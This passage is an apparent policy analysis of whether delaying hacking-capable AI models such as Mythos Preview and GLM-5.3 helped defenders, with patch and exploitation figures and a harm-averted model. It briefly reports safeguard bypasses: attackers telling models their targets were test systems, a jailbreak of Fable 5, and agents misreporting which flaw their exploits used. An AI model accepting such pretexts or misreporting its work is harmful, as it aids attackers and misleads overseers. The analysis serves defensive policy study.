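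OpenAI soon offered something similar. It released GPT-5.5 in April, and in May it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses far fewer requests. If a user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw, the public model declines, a middle version for defensive work writes the code, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs the attack on a test server.

An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly level with Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The two companies' models were close on AISI's 32-step network attack, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. But the claim looks too generous for exploits, because OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was no smarter than ordinary GPT-5.5, which was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI improved GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)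 reported that the updated version beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Anthropic therefore lost its lead quickly, but defenders kept their head start over attackers. OpenAI vetted the people who got its least restricted model, so an attacker still had to get past a developer's safeguards. The main effect of OpenAI's programme was probably to give more defenders a strong model.

Anthropic widened access too. In May it said it would make models of this class generally available once it had much stronger safeguards, which it believed no company yet had. It later extended access to 150 more organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though after the government-ordered withdrawal only some trusted organisations could use Mythos 5.

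The head start ended when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks.

### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic's best-known figure is the more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that Glasswing found in about a month. It covers the partners' own software, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic follows the industry convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The secrecy is sensible, but Anthropic did not report in its update how many of these flaws partners had confirmed or repaired.

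A few partners reported their own results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This is the best public evidence that the head start improved widely used software, because Mozilla had already fixed the vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious. It thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, so they may not be typical.

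The record is much fuller for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as severe as the model had rated them.

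Far fewer flaws had been reported to the people who could repair the code. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 projects, of which 97 had been patched.

Patrick Garrity has followed these numbers since April for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and dashboard. The later counts of reports and patches come from Garrity's analyses of Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual flaws.

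| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported and 0.6% of those it had found. The true number of patches is probably higher. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that in September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed only 202, and he could not reconcile the two. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and it says some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

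For open-source software, the head start helped only with the flaws that maintainers patched by the end of August, somewhere around 200 to 420. More than half of the reports in the November row came after the weights of GLM-5.3 were public. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check its findings, and overloaded maintainers have asked it to slow down.

Many of the flaws were also less serious than Claude's ratings indicated. Garrity looked at entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 Glasswing reports. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Curl is one project among hundreds, but this result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's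 statement that 94.2% of findings are genuine.

### Did defenders need Mythos Preview?

Others would have found some of these flaws anyway. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws in Garrity's September analysis before Anthropic reported them. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. In June, the security company Aisle claimed that its own AI system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. Aisle sells that system, so its claim should be treated with as much caution as Anthropic's.

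Anthropic's own figures support part of this criticism. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were fixing their own code, which is much quicker than persuading volunteers to fix theirs. Still, this is several times the number of open-source patches from Glasswing, and the customers didn't need access to a restricted model.

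Mozilla's results suggest the opposite, although it compared two versions of Firefox and may not have searched both equally hard. Anthropic says public models find many flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If that is right, the restriction hurt attackers more than the defenders it excluded, because attackers need a working exploit and defenders can often fix a flaw without one. An exploit does help defenders prove that a flaw is real.

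### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

The date the head start ended depends on whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave each model 410 attempts at ExploitBench's flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, ten per flaw. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of its attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a gap that could easily be chance.

Anthropic's second test measured how often a model could take control of which instructions a program runs next. GLM-5.3 did so in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, which are too few successes to rank the two models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of the tasks, which is more informative than the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

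Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another test the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

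Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers and governments consider Chinese open-weight models dangerous. Fasano and colleagues emphasise how easily attackers can get around GLM-5.3's safeguards, which is also an argument for buying Claude. But Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 writes exploits, since the comparison shows that a free model nearly equals one Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell.

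CAISI, which has no model to sell, reached a compatible result on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting back four months from GLM-5.3's announcement gives mid-April, just after Mythos Preview appeared. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it isn't disinterested either, but it had no obvious reason to favour a four-month estimate.

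The two models may still differ on long attacks. GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and Anthropic's comparison covers only exploits. By September, a criminal could get an exploit from GLM-5.3, but the model was less reliable at carrying out an entire break-in unaided.

### Exploitation from January to August

If the restriction greatly reduced hacking, one might expect fewer attacks on software flaws while it lasted. Google's threat researchers saw more. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises their data up to August 2026:

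| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| Monthly average | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google observed attacks on only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed during the year.

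The weights of GLM-5.3 were public for only the last few days of this period, so they can't explain the increase in exploitation. Attackers used weaker open-weight models, closed models whose safeguards they bypassed, or no AI. Restricting Mythos Preview did not stop exploitation from growing, but the data can't show whether it would have grown faster without the restriction, especially because the totals combine the months before and after April.

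Finding flaws can also help attackers, at least for a while. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after disclosure. AI tools may make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. For example, an AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week.

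Glasswing could have had the same side effect, since it disclosed thousands of flaws to busy maintainers, but there is little sign of this so far. In his November analysis, Garrity found that attackers were exploiting almost none of the published Glasswing vulnerabilities. He treats this as evidence that the programme's findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. Another possible explanation is that users installed the patches before attackers took an interest, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

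### Black October

Some experts called October 2026 "Black October" because so much bad security news arrived at once. The individual incidents mostly don't support blaming GLM-5.3, whose weights were released about seven weeks before the month began.

The most serious news was the discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language researchers can identify. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a PHP server. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, explains that two groups of defenders found them. The company Calif used OpenAI's models under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security company Wiz used Google's models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but could not make one work. According to Mother Jones, researchers first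 managed it in August, with models that included an OpenAI release from July.

So defenders with closed models found the flaws, much as Glasswing intended. But details of the exploit leaked before the patch was ready, and OpenAI's announcement on the same day drew far more attention to them. The maintainers issued fixes on 21 October, but these did not cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions. Once the details were public, attackers no longer needed a model capable of finding the flaws.

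Some of the month's other news had even less to do with open-weight models:

- The Indian company eMudhra had generated the secret keys that protect its website certificates so badly that one of them was simply the number 4. The mistake dated from April 2025, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) recounts.
- Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in one update, and attackers were already exploiting only one of them. The Center for AI Safety reports that Claude apparently helped to find many of the flaws.
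- An attack hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that they could build exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes with about $6 of AI use, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI.

Criminals also carried out large attacks that certainly involved AI. Reuters reported that one criminal had used AI agents to attack more than 100 companies. Microsoft described another hacker who used an AI tool called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Hackers also largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, using models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceX. They apparently got around some safeguards by telling the models that the targets were test systems.

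The Latin American attacks show how hard it is to isolate the effect of open weights, because the hackers used both Moonshot's open-weight models and Anthropic's closed Claude models. Withholding every open-weight model might have slowed the hackers down, but they would still have had access to Claude.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would have sped up an existing trend instead of creating a new kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which had reached the same level of capability, had been available to download for over a month and little had visibly changed.

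Lambert was responding to much more pessimistic predictions. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers could choose from unknown flaws in nearly all software.

Black October made Lambert less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software, and he gives more credit to those who had warned of such a period in measured terms. He had seen technology companies having to work much harder but had not seen public infrastructure fail, and he still distinguishes between the two.

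He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a page. His point is fair about the number of attacks but weaker about their severity, because criminals have long experience luring people to web pages.

A bigger problem with his use of GLM-5.3 as evidence is that a quiet September does not show that the restriction was unnecessary. By the time the model's weights came out, Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that an attacker could otherwise have looked for in April, and other partners had been repairing their own products for months. If the restriction worked, GLM-5.3 should have done less damage in September than Mythos Preview would have done in April. One month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and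 many victims discover a break-in late.

Lambert could reply that defenders repaired too little for this to matter much. The open-source record supports him, since defenders patched a few hundred of the tens of thousands of possible flaws. The partners may have repaired enough to matter, but most of their record is still secret.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate about Mythos distracts from models that criminals can already run privately. He describes cybercrime as an economy of specialists who sell one another access, payment services and tools. Because no single task limits cybercrime, a model that is better at writing exploits would change it less than a private model that helps with everything. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 was already good enough to help in this way in June, so the danger doesn't depend on anyone matching Mythos Preview. If Saxe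 is right, Anthropic's restriction matters less, and open weights are more dangerous than Lambert believes.

Lawfare, a publication on law and security, expects everyone eventually to have a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and concludes that governments should concentrate on securing their systems, which is compatible with either view. This is convincing for the long run, but it doesn't settle whether gaining five months was worthwhile, because securing systems takes time and a temporary restriction can provide some.

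### What a fair comparison would need

The effect of holding back Mythos Preview is the difference between what happened after April and what would have happened if Anthropic had acted differently. It had at least two other options. It could have published the weights, which nobody expected, or sold the model to the public with its existing safeguards. Lambert's argument is about published weights. A public launch with imperfect safeguards was the more realistic alternative. It would have helped more defenders than holding the model back did, while giving attackers a less convenient tool than published weights.

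A fair estimate would count only the flaws that defenders fixed because they had Mythos Preview, not those they would have found with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It would also depend on how many users installed the patches before September.

The hardest part is estimating how many of those flaws attackers would have used. At the rate in Google's data, attackers would exploit only about 23 of 10,000 vulnerabilities. But that rate comes from a period when few attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview, and it might have been much higher if more had. The number of victims per exploited flaw also varies, from almost none to many thousands.

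Monthly figures from Google would also help, because researchers could compare attacks before April, from April to August, and after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Investigators would also need to record which model the attackers used, but they often can't, because a model run on a private computer leaves no records with its developer. Closed models will therefore tend to look more involved in crime, relative to open-weight models, than they are.

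Researchers could test whether the restriction helped by comparing products that Glasswing covered with similar products it did not. If it helped, attackers should have had less success since September against the software that partners had scanned. Anthropic chose partners with unusually important software, which is also especially attractive to attackers, so researchers would also have to compare each product with its own earlier record. They would need to know when the partners found and patched each flaw. Anthropic has promised to publish much more detail once the patches are widely installed.

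## When does a delay leave the world better defended?

A delay leaves the world better defended if defences improve faster during it than they would have otherwise. This is possible but difficult for software flaws, because AI models now find flaws within hours, while people often need weeks or months to fix them and install the fixes. Biological defences can take years, and some synthetic images do harm that no fix can prevent.

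### The case for using the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She prefers preparing during this period to nonproliferation, by which she means trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors indefinitely.

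Toner's reason is that the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, so a government trying to control every model good enough to attack a power grid would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until the traces in a large plot of land are enough to make one. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that this physical bottleneck made nuclear nonproliferation somewhat enforceable, though at enormous cost.

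Toner still supports short delays because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because people can start preparing as soon as they clearly see a dangerous ability coming. She admits that the buffer might be too short or the preparations too hard. She described open-weight models at the time as months or years behind. AISI's latest estimate for hacking, four to seven months, is at the short end of that range.

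Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide adaptation into three kinds of measure, according to when they take effect:

- Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, for instance because criminals expect to be caught.
- Defence makes it less likely that an attack succeeds, for instance because a hospital has installed its patches.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack has succeeded, for instance because the hospital has backup power and has practised restoring its systems.

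Unlike patches, remedies work whichever flaw the attacker used, and the hospital can prepare them without access to a restricted model. A delay can therefore help organisations that never see the model, as long as somebody warns them and they have the money and staff to act.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to gain time for such measures, but warn that people may not use the time well. Society, for example, took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

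A delay should be judged by comparing defences at its end with what they would have been by then if the developer had released the model to everyone, rather than with defences at its start. Under a full release, all defenders would have had the model, and real attacks would have given them an urgent reason to use it. A restriction therefore leaves the world better defended only if the selected defenders, working before the attacks begin, achieve more than everyone would have achieved under attack. Some organisations could end up less prepared, such as a hospital that would have used the model to check its own systems but could not get access.

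### What better defences add to the invented example

In the invented example of 100 break-ins a month, the gate blocked 80% of them for the first five months. A substitute then appeared, and 90% of the blocked break-ins resumed. Over two years, the gate prevented 552 of 2,400 break-ins. That calculation assumed nobody used the five months to improve their defences.

Suppose instead that defenders repair enough software during the head start to cut later monthly harm by 30%, compared with what it would otherwise have been. Without the repairs, there would be 92 break-ins a month once the substitute was available. With them, there are about 64. Over the remaining 19 months this prevents another 524 break-ins, so the total rises to about 1,076, or 45%. If d is the share of later harm that the repairs prevent, the general formula is:

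Harm averted = bH[L + (1 − s)(T − L)] + dH[1 − b(1 − s)](T − L)

A small improvement in defences can prevent as much harm as a longer delay. In the original example, cutting later harm by just over 4% prevents 72 break-ins, the same number that a sixth month of lag would have added. Better defences also keep working if every attacker switches to the substitute. In that case, adding the repairs to the gate raises the number of break-ins prevented from 400 to 970.

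The 30% is an optimistic assumption, and assuming that the benefit lasts all 19 months is just as optimistic. Defenders might have made the same repairs a few months later if the model had been public from the start, in which case the head start gives them only a temporary advantage. Early access could also increase later harm, for example if attackers study the resulting published repairs before users install them. The table shows how many break-ins are prevented in total in each case.

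| Effect on later monthly harm | Effect lasts 6 months | Effect lasts 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 497 | 377 |
| No change | 552 | 552 |
| Falls by 10% | 607 | 727 |
| Falls by 30% | 718 | 1,076 |

Nobody has measured d for a real delay, and the number of repaired flaws is a poor substitute. Repairing 30% of known flaws might barely reduce harm if attackers can use the other 70%, or might reduce it by much more than 30% if the repaired flaws were the easiest to exploit.

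### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects users only once they install a version that repairs it. Before that, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and decide how serious it is, and a maintainer has to accept a repair and release the new version.

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026 shows how uneven these steps have become. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes how AI agents first picked out the about 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents searched that code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. A third group took 30 hours to test them on isolated machines and reproduced 1,724.

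The agents then wrote exploits that let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

The system also wrote a patch for each flaw, but maintainers had patched only 61 of the 948 in the main version of Linux when the ten-day scan and analysis ended. Another 43 had patches waiting for inclusion, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. Some of those 61 patches may have had nothing to do with OpenAI, because 360 of the flaws were already known, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*.

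At 61 patches every ten days, the maintainers would need about five months to deal with all 948, roughly as long as the head start Mythos Preview gave defenders. Their real pace was probably faster, since they couldn't start until OpenAI had reported flaws to them. But OpenAI reported the most serious flaws first, and maintainers may feel less urgency about the rest.

Part of the delay comes from OpenAI's security researchers reviewing every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. If OpenAI had skipped this review, the maintainers would have had to do it themselves.

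A patch in the main version of Linux protects a server only after the organisation that packages that server's version of Linux adds the patch and the server's administrator installs the update.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives figures for these last steps in other products. For 18 repairs to Firefox, which downloads its updates automatically, the median time between a repair appearing in the public code and its release to users was 19 days. With Windows, the delay comes after release. Under Microsoft's automatic service for organisations, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled machines, and the service doesn't force a restart until day 11.

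| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2,308 possible Linux bugs | 12 hours |
| Automated confirmation | 1,724 bugs reproduced | 30 hours |
| Repair | 61 of 948 Linux flaws patched | By the end of ten days |
| Release | Median Firefox repair | 19 days |
| Installation | Windows computers in organisations | 7 days to reach 90%, forced restart on day 11 |

These figures come from different products, so adding them up would be misleading, but they suggest that the slow steps come after automated confirmation. Human review and repair are probably the slowest steps for most open-source software, as they were for Project Glasswing, where most of the reported flaws were still unpatched months later.

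For a hospital, the slowest step may be installing the patch. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance periods, or software that only the supplier can change. Five months may be too short to update such a device, even if the supplier has the patch on the first day.

A developer could therefore often make a delay more useful by paying people to check and repair flaws than by finding more of them. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla, which is well staffed, made about as many security fixes in April 2026 as in the previous 14 months, but most open-source projects have far fewer staff.

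Defenders also have to search again with each new model. Clubic reports that Mozilla's engineers had already searched Firefox with several generations of leading models when OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more critical flaws. On Linux, the same search tools produced working exploits for 166 flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol and 948 with GPT-6 Cyber. A head start with one model lets defenders fix some of the flaws that model can find, but leaves others that the next model can find.

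Xiao and colleagues think preventing whole classes of flaw is more durable, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. This would protect users against future models too. But the Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and nobody could rewrite much of it in five months.

### How published repairs inform attackers

Experts used to take a long time to work out a flaw from its patch, which gave users a chance to update. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch.

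Leading models have removed most of that time. Given the 18 Firefox repairs, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It finished the first in just under an hour, when the repaired version of Firefox would still have been 18 days from release. Xiao and colleagues ran this test on Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, so the exploits did not have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. In a separate test on 21 Windows repairs, the model built eight complete exploits at an average cost of about $2,000.

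Administrators who put off updates for flaws rated unlikely to be exploited may also now be leaving dangerous ones open. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them.

Few attackers could use Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn repairs into working exploits when Mozilla had published them in Firefox's code but not yet released them to users. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. They gave the model up to 48 hours and only information that was public when each version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these repairs as ordinary improvements, so the model had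 to work out which changes concerned security.

GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

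The result is serious but less general than it sounds. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, and a real attacker would have to pay for some of that. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, after Epoch reported it, so the same approach should now be harder.

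GLM-5.3 also failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They expected the weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to be released in early November.

Firefox now releases updates every week, but this did not protect the six versions. Ament and colleagues recommend that maintainers keep repairs private until they can release them, and avoid publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla plans to stagger repairs to different layers of the browser's defences, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next. Mozilla already keeps some of its tests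 secret until users have the update, since a test can reveal what triggers a flaw.

Secrecy has drawbacks for open-source projects, which depend on outsiders to read and check their code. It also may not work for long, because Mythos Preview could build exploits for Windows without seeing the source code, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this too.

For a developer planning a delay, when users install a repair therefore matters more than when someone finds the flaw. If users install the repair before the substitute appears, attackers gain little by studying it later. But if the repair is public and many users still haven't installed it when the substitute appears, anyone with the substitute can use the repair as a guide to the flaw. Every published repair from OpenAI's October work on Linux creates this danger until users install it, because GLM-5.3 was already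 available when the search began. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 can exploit these flaws, but Help Net Security quotes OpenAI as expecting that "less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed".

Defenders still have reason to repair flaws, because an unrepaired flaw is safer than a published repair only if attackers would never have found it. That was a reasonable assumption for many obscure flaws when searching for them took months of expert work, but it is much less reasonable if an attacker will soon be able to search the same code in 12 hours.

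### Who should get early access?

Anthropic gave early access mainly to organisations whose software many others depend on. This makes sense if access has to be limited, because one repair by Mozilla can protect Firefox's 200 million users. But it can leave users of smaller products in more danger for a while.

The blogger ppb1701, in *271 that’s the number they’re telling you*, gives the example of LibreWolf, Waterfox, Pale Moon and Basilisk, browsers that small teams have built from Firefox's code. None of these teams had access through Glasswing. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in shared code, they have to copy the fix into their own browser, and sometimes only one person is available to do it at weekends. Until then, attackers can learn about the flaw from Mozilla's published fix and exploit it against the smaller browser's users, many of whom chose it because they cared about security.

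OpenAI gives more defenders access to its models after vetting them, and it also provides security engineers to help. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in which engineers use the company's models to look for flaws in open-source software, then check the findings and help with the repairs. OpenAI argued that discovery alone doesn't protect users, and that many maintainers were already dealing with more reports in the same limited time. Its partner, the security company Trail of Bits, reported in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the engineers found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week.

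Broader access probably helps most when it goes to people who can change the code themselves. A maintainer who finds a flaw can fix it the same day, while an outsider has to report it and wait for a maintainer to get to it. If an AI developer can give access to another 100 organisations, choosing 100 small software projects may do more good than choosing 100 research companies that will all send reports to the same maintainers.

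Each additional organisation also means more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse, and small projects are often the least able to protect theirs. OpenAI argues for wider access but has so far limited its strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few specialists. A developer could reasonably offer its strongest model to a few defenders and a slightly weaker one to many more. GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 exploitable Linux flaws, far fewer than GPT-6 Cyber but still more than most projects could repair quickly.

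### Biology and synthetic images

Biological defences can't reach everyone overnight, because researchers have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it on people, manufacturers have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to patients. Even the exceptionally fast work on Covid-19 vaccines took 11 months from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to December, when Britain authorised the first vaccine that had been tested in a large trial. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only four to eight months.

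Covid researchers also knew which virus they were fighting, whereas defenders preparing for an AI-assisted attack usually don't know which pathogen it will involve. They would therefore struggle to finish a specific vaccine during the delay. Toner suggests investing instead in defenses that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals or a universal flu vaccine. Scientists have worked on universal flu vaccines for many years without producing one for general use, and a few extra months are unlikely to change that.

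Other measures on Toner's list could be much quicker. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and require companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. Screening orders is a form of avoidance because it makes the materials for a weapon harder to obtain. Toner says she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers these as examples, not as a plan.

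Because biological defences take so long, governments and developers shouldn't wait for a restricted model before they start building them. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. A developer may still have good reason to restrict a biologically dangerous model for a few months, because even postponing a pandemic would be valuable, but it shouldn't expect the main defences to be ready when the restriction ends.

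How much a delay helps against synthetic images depends on whether the harm comes from deceiving people. Bernardi and colleagues discuss fake videos meant to influence an election. Websites can label or remove them, and cameras and editing programs can record the origin of genuine footage to help people verify it. If manipulation has clearly affected the result, a government can in extreme cases rerun the election. A delay could give websites and camera makers time to introduce some of these measures.

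Even these defences can have side effects. Bernardi and colleagues warn that if people believe they can't tell real recordings from fake ones, politicians may find it easier to dismiss genuine evidence against them. A public campaign about fake videos could make this worse if it teaches people to distrust everything.

Proof that an image is fake does much less for someone whose face appears in a sexual image. The image can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows a model made it. Websites can remove copies, but they can't delete those on private computers or make people forget the image. Most useful measures are therefore forms of avoidance, such as criminal penalties and action against the services that produce these images. New laws are rarely passed and enforced within a few months, so unless one is already close to passing, a short delay mostly postpones the abuse.

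## Why does it matter that released weights cannot be recalled?

A developer that discovers a problem with a closed model can fix it for every user or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can only offer a corrected version and warn people. Checking for danger therefore matters more before publishing weights than before a closed release, unless a rival is likely to publish the same capability anyway. But users of a closed model can lose a tool they depend on if the developer withdraws it.

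### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted defenders. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both, and the company shut off access for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

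Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of such controls against a particular frontier model.

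Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it also said the government had given it no detailed written support for the order. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak.

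During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 in July got the new classifier, regardless of whether they wanted it.

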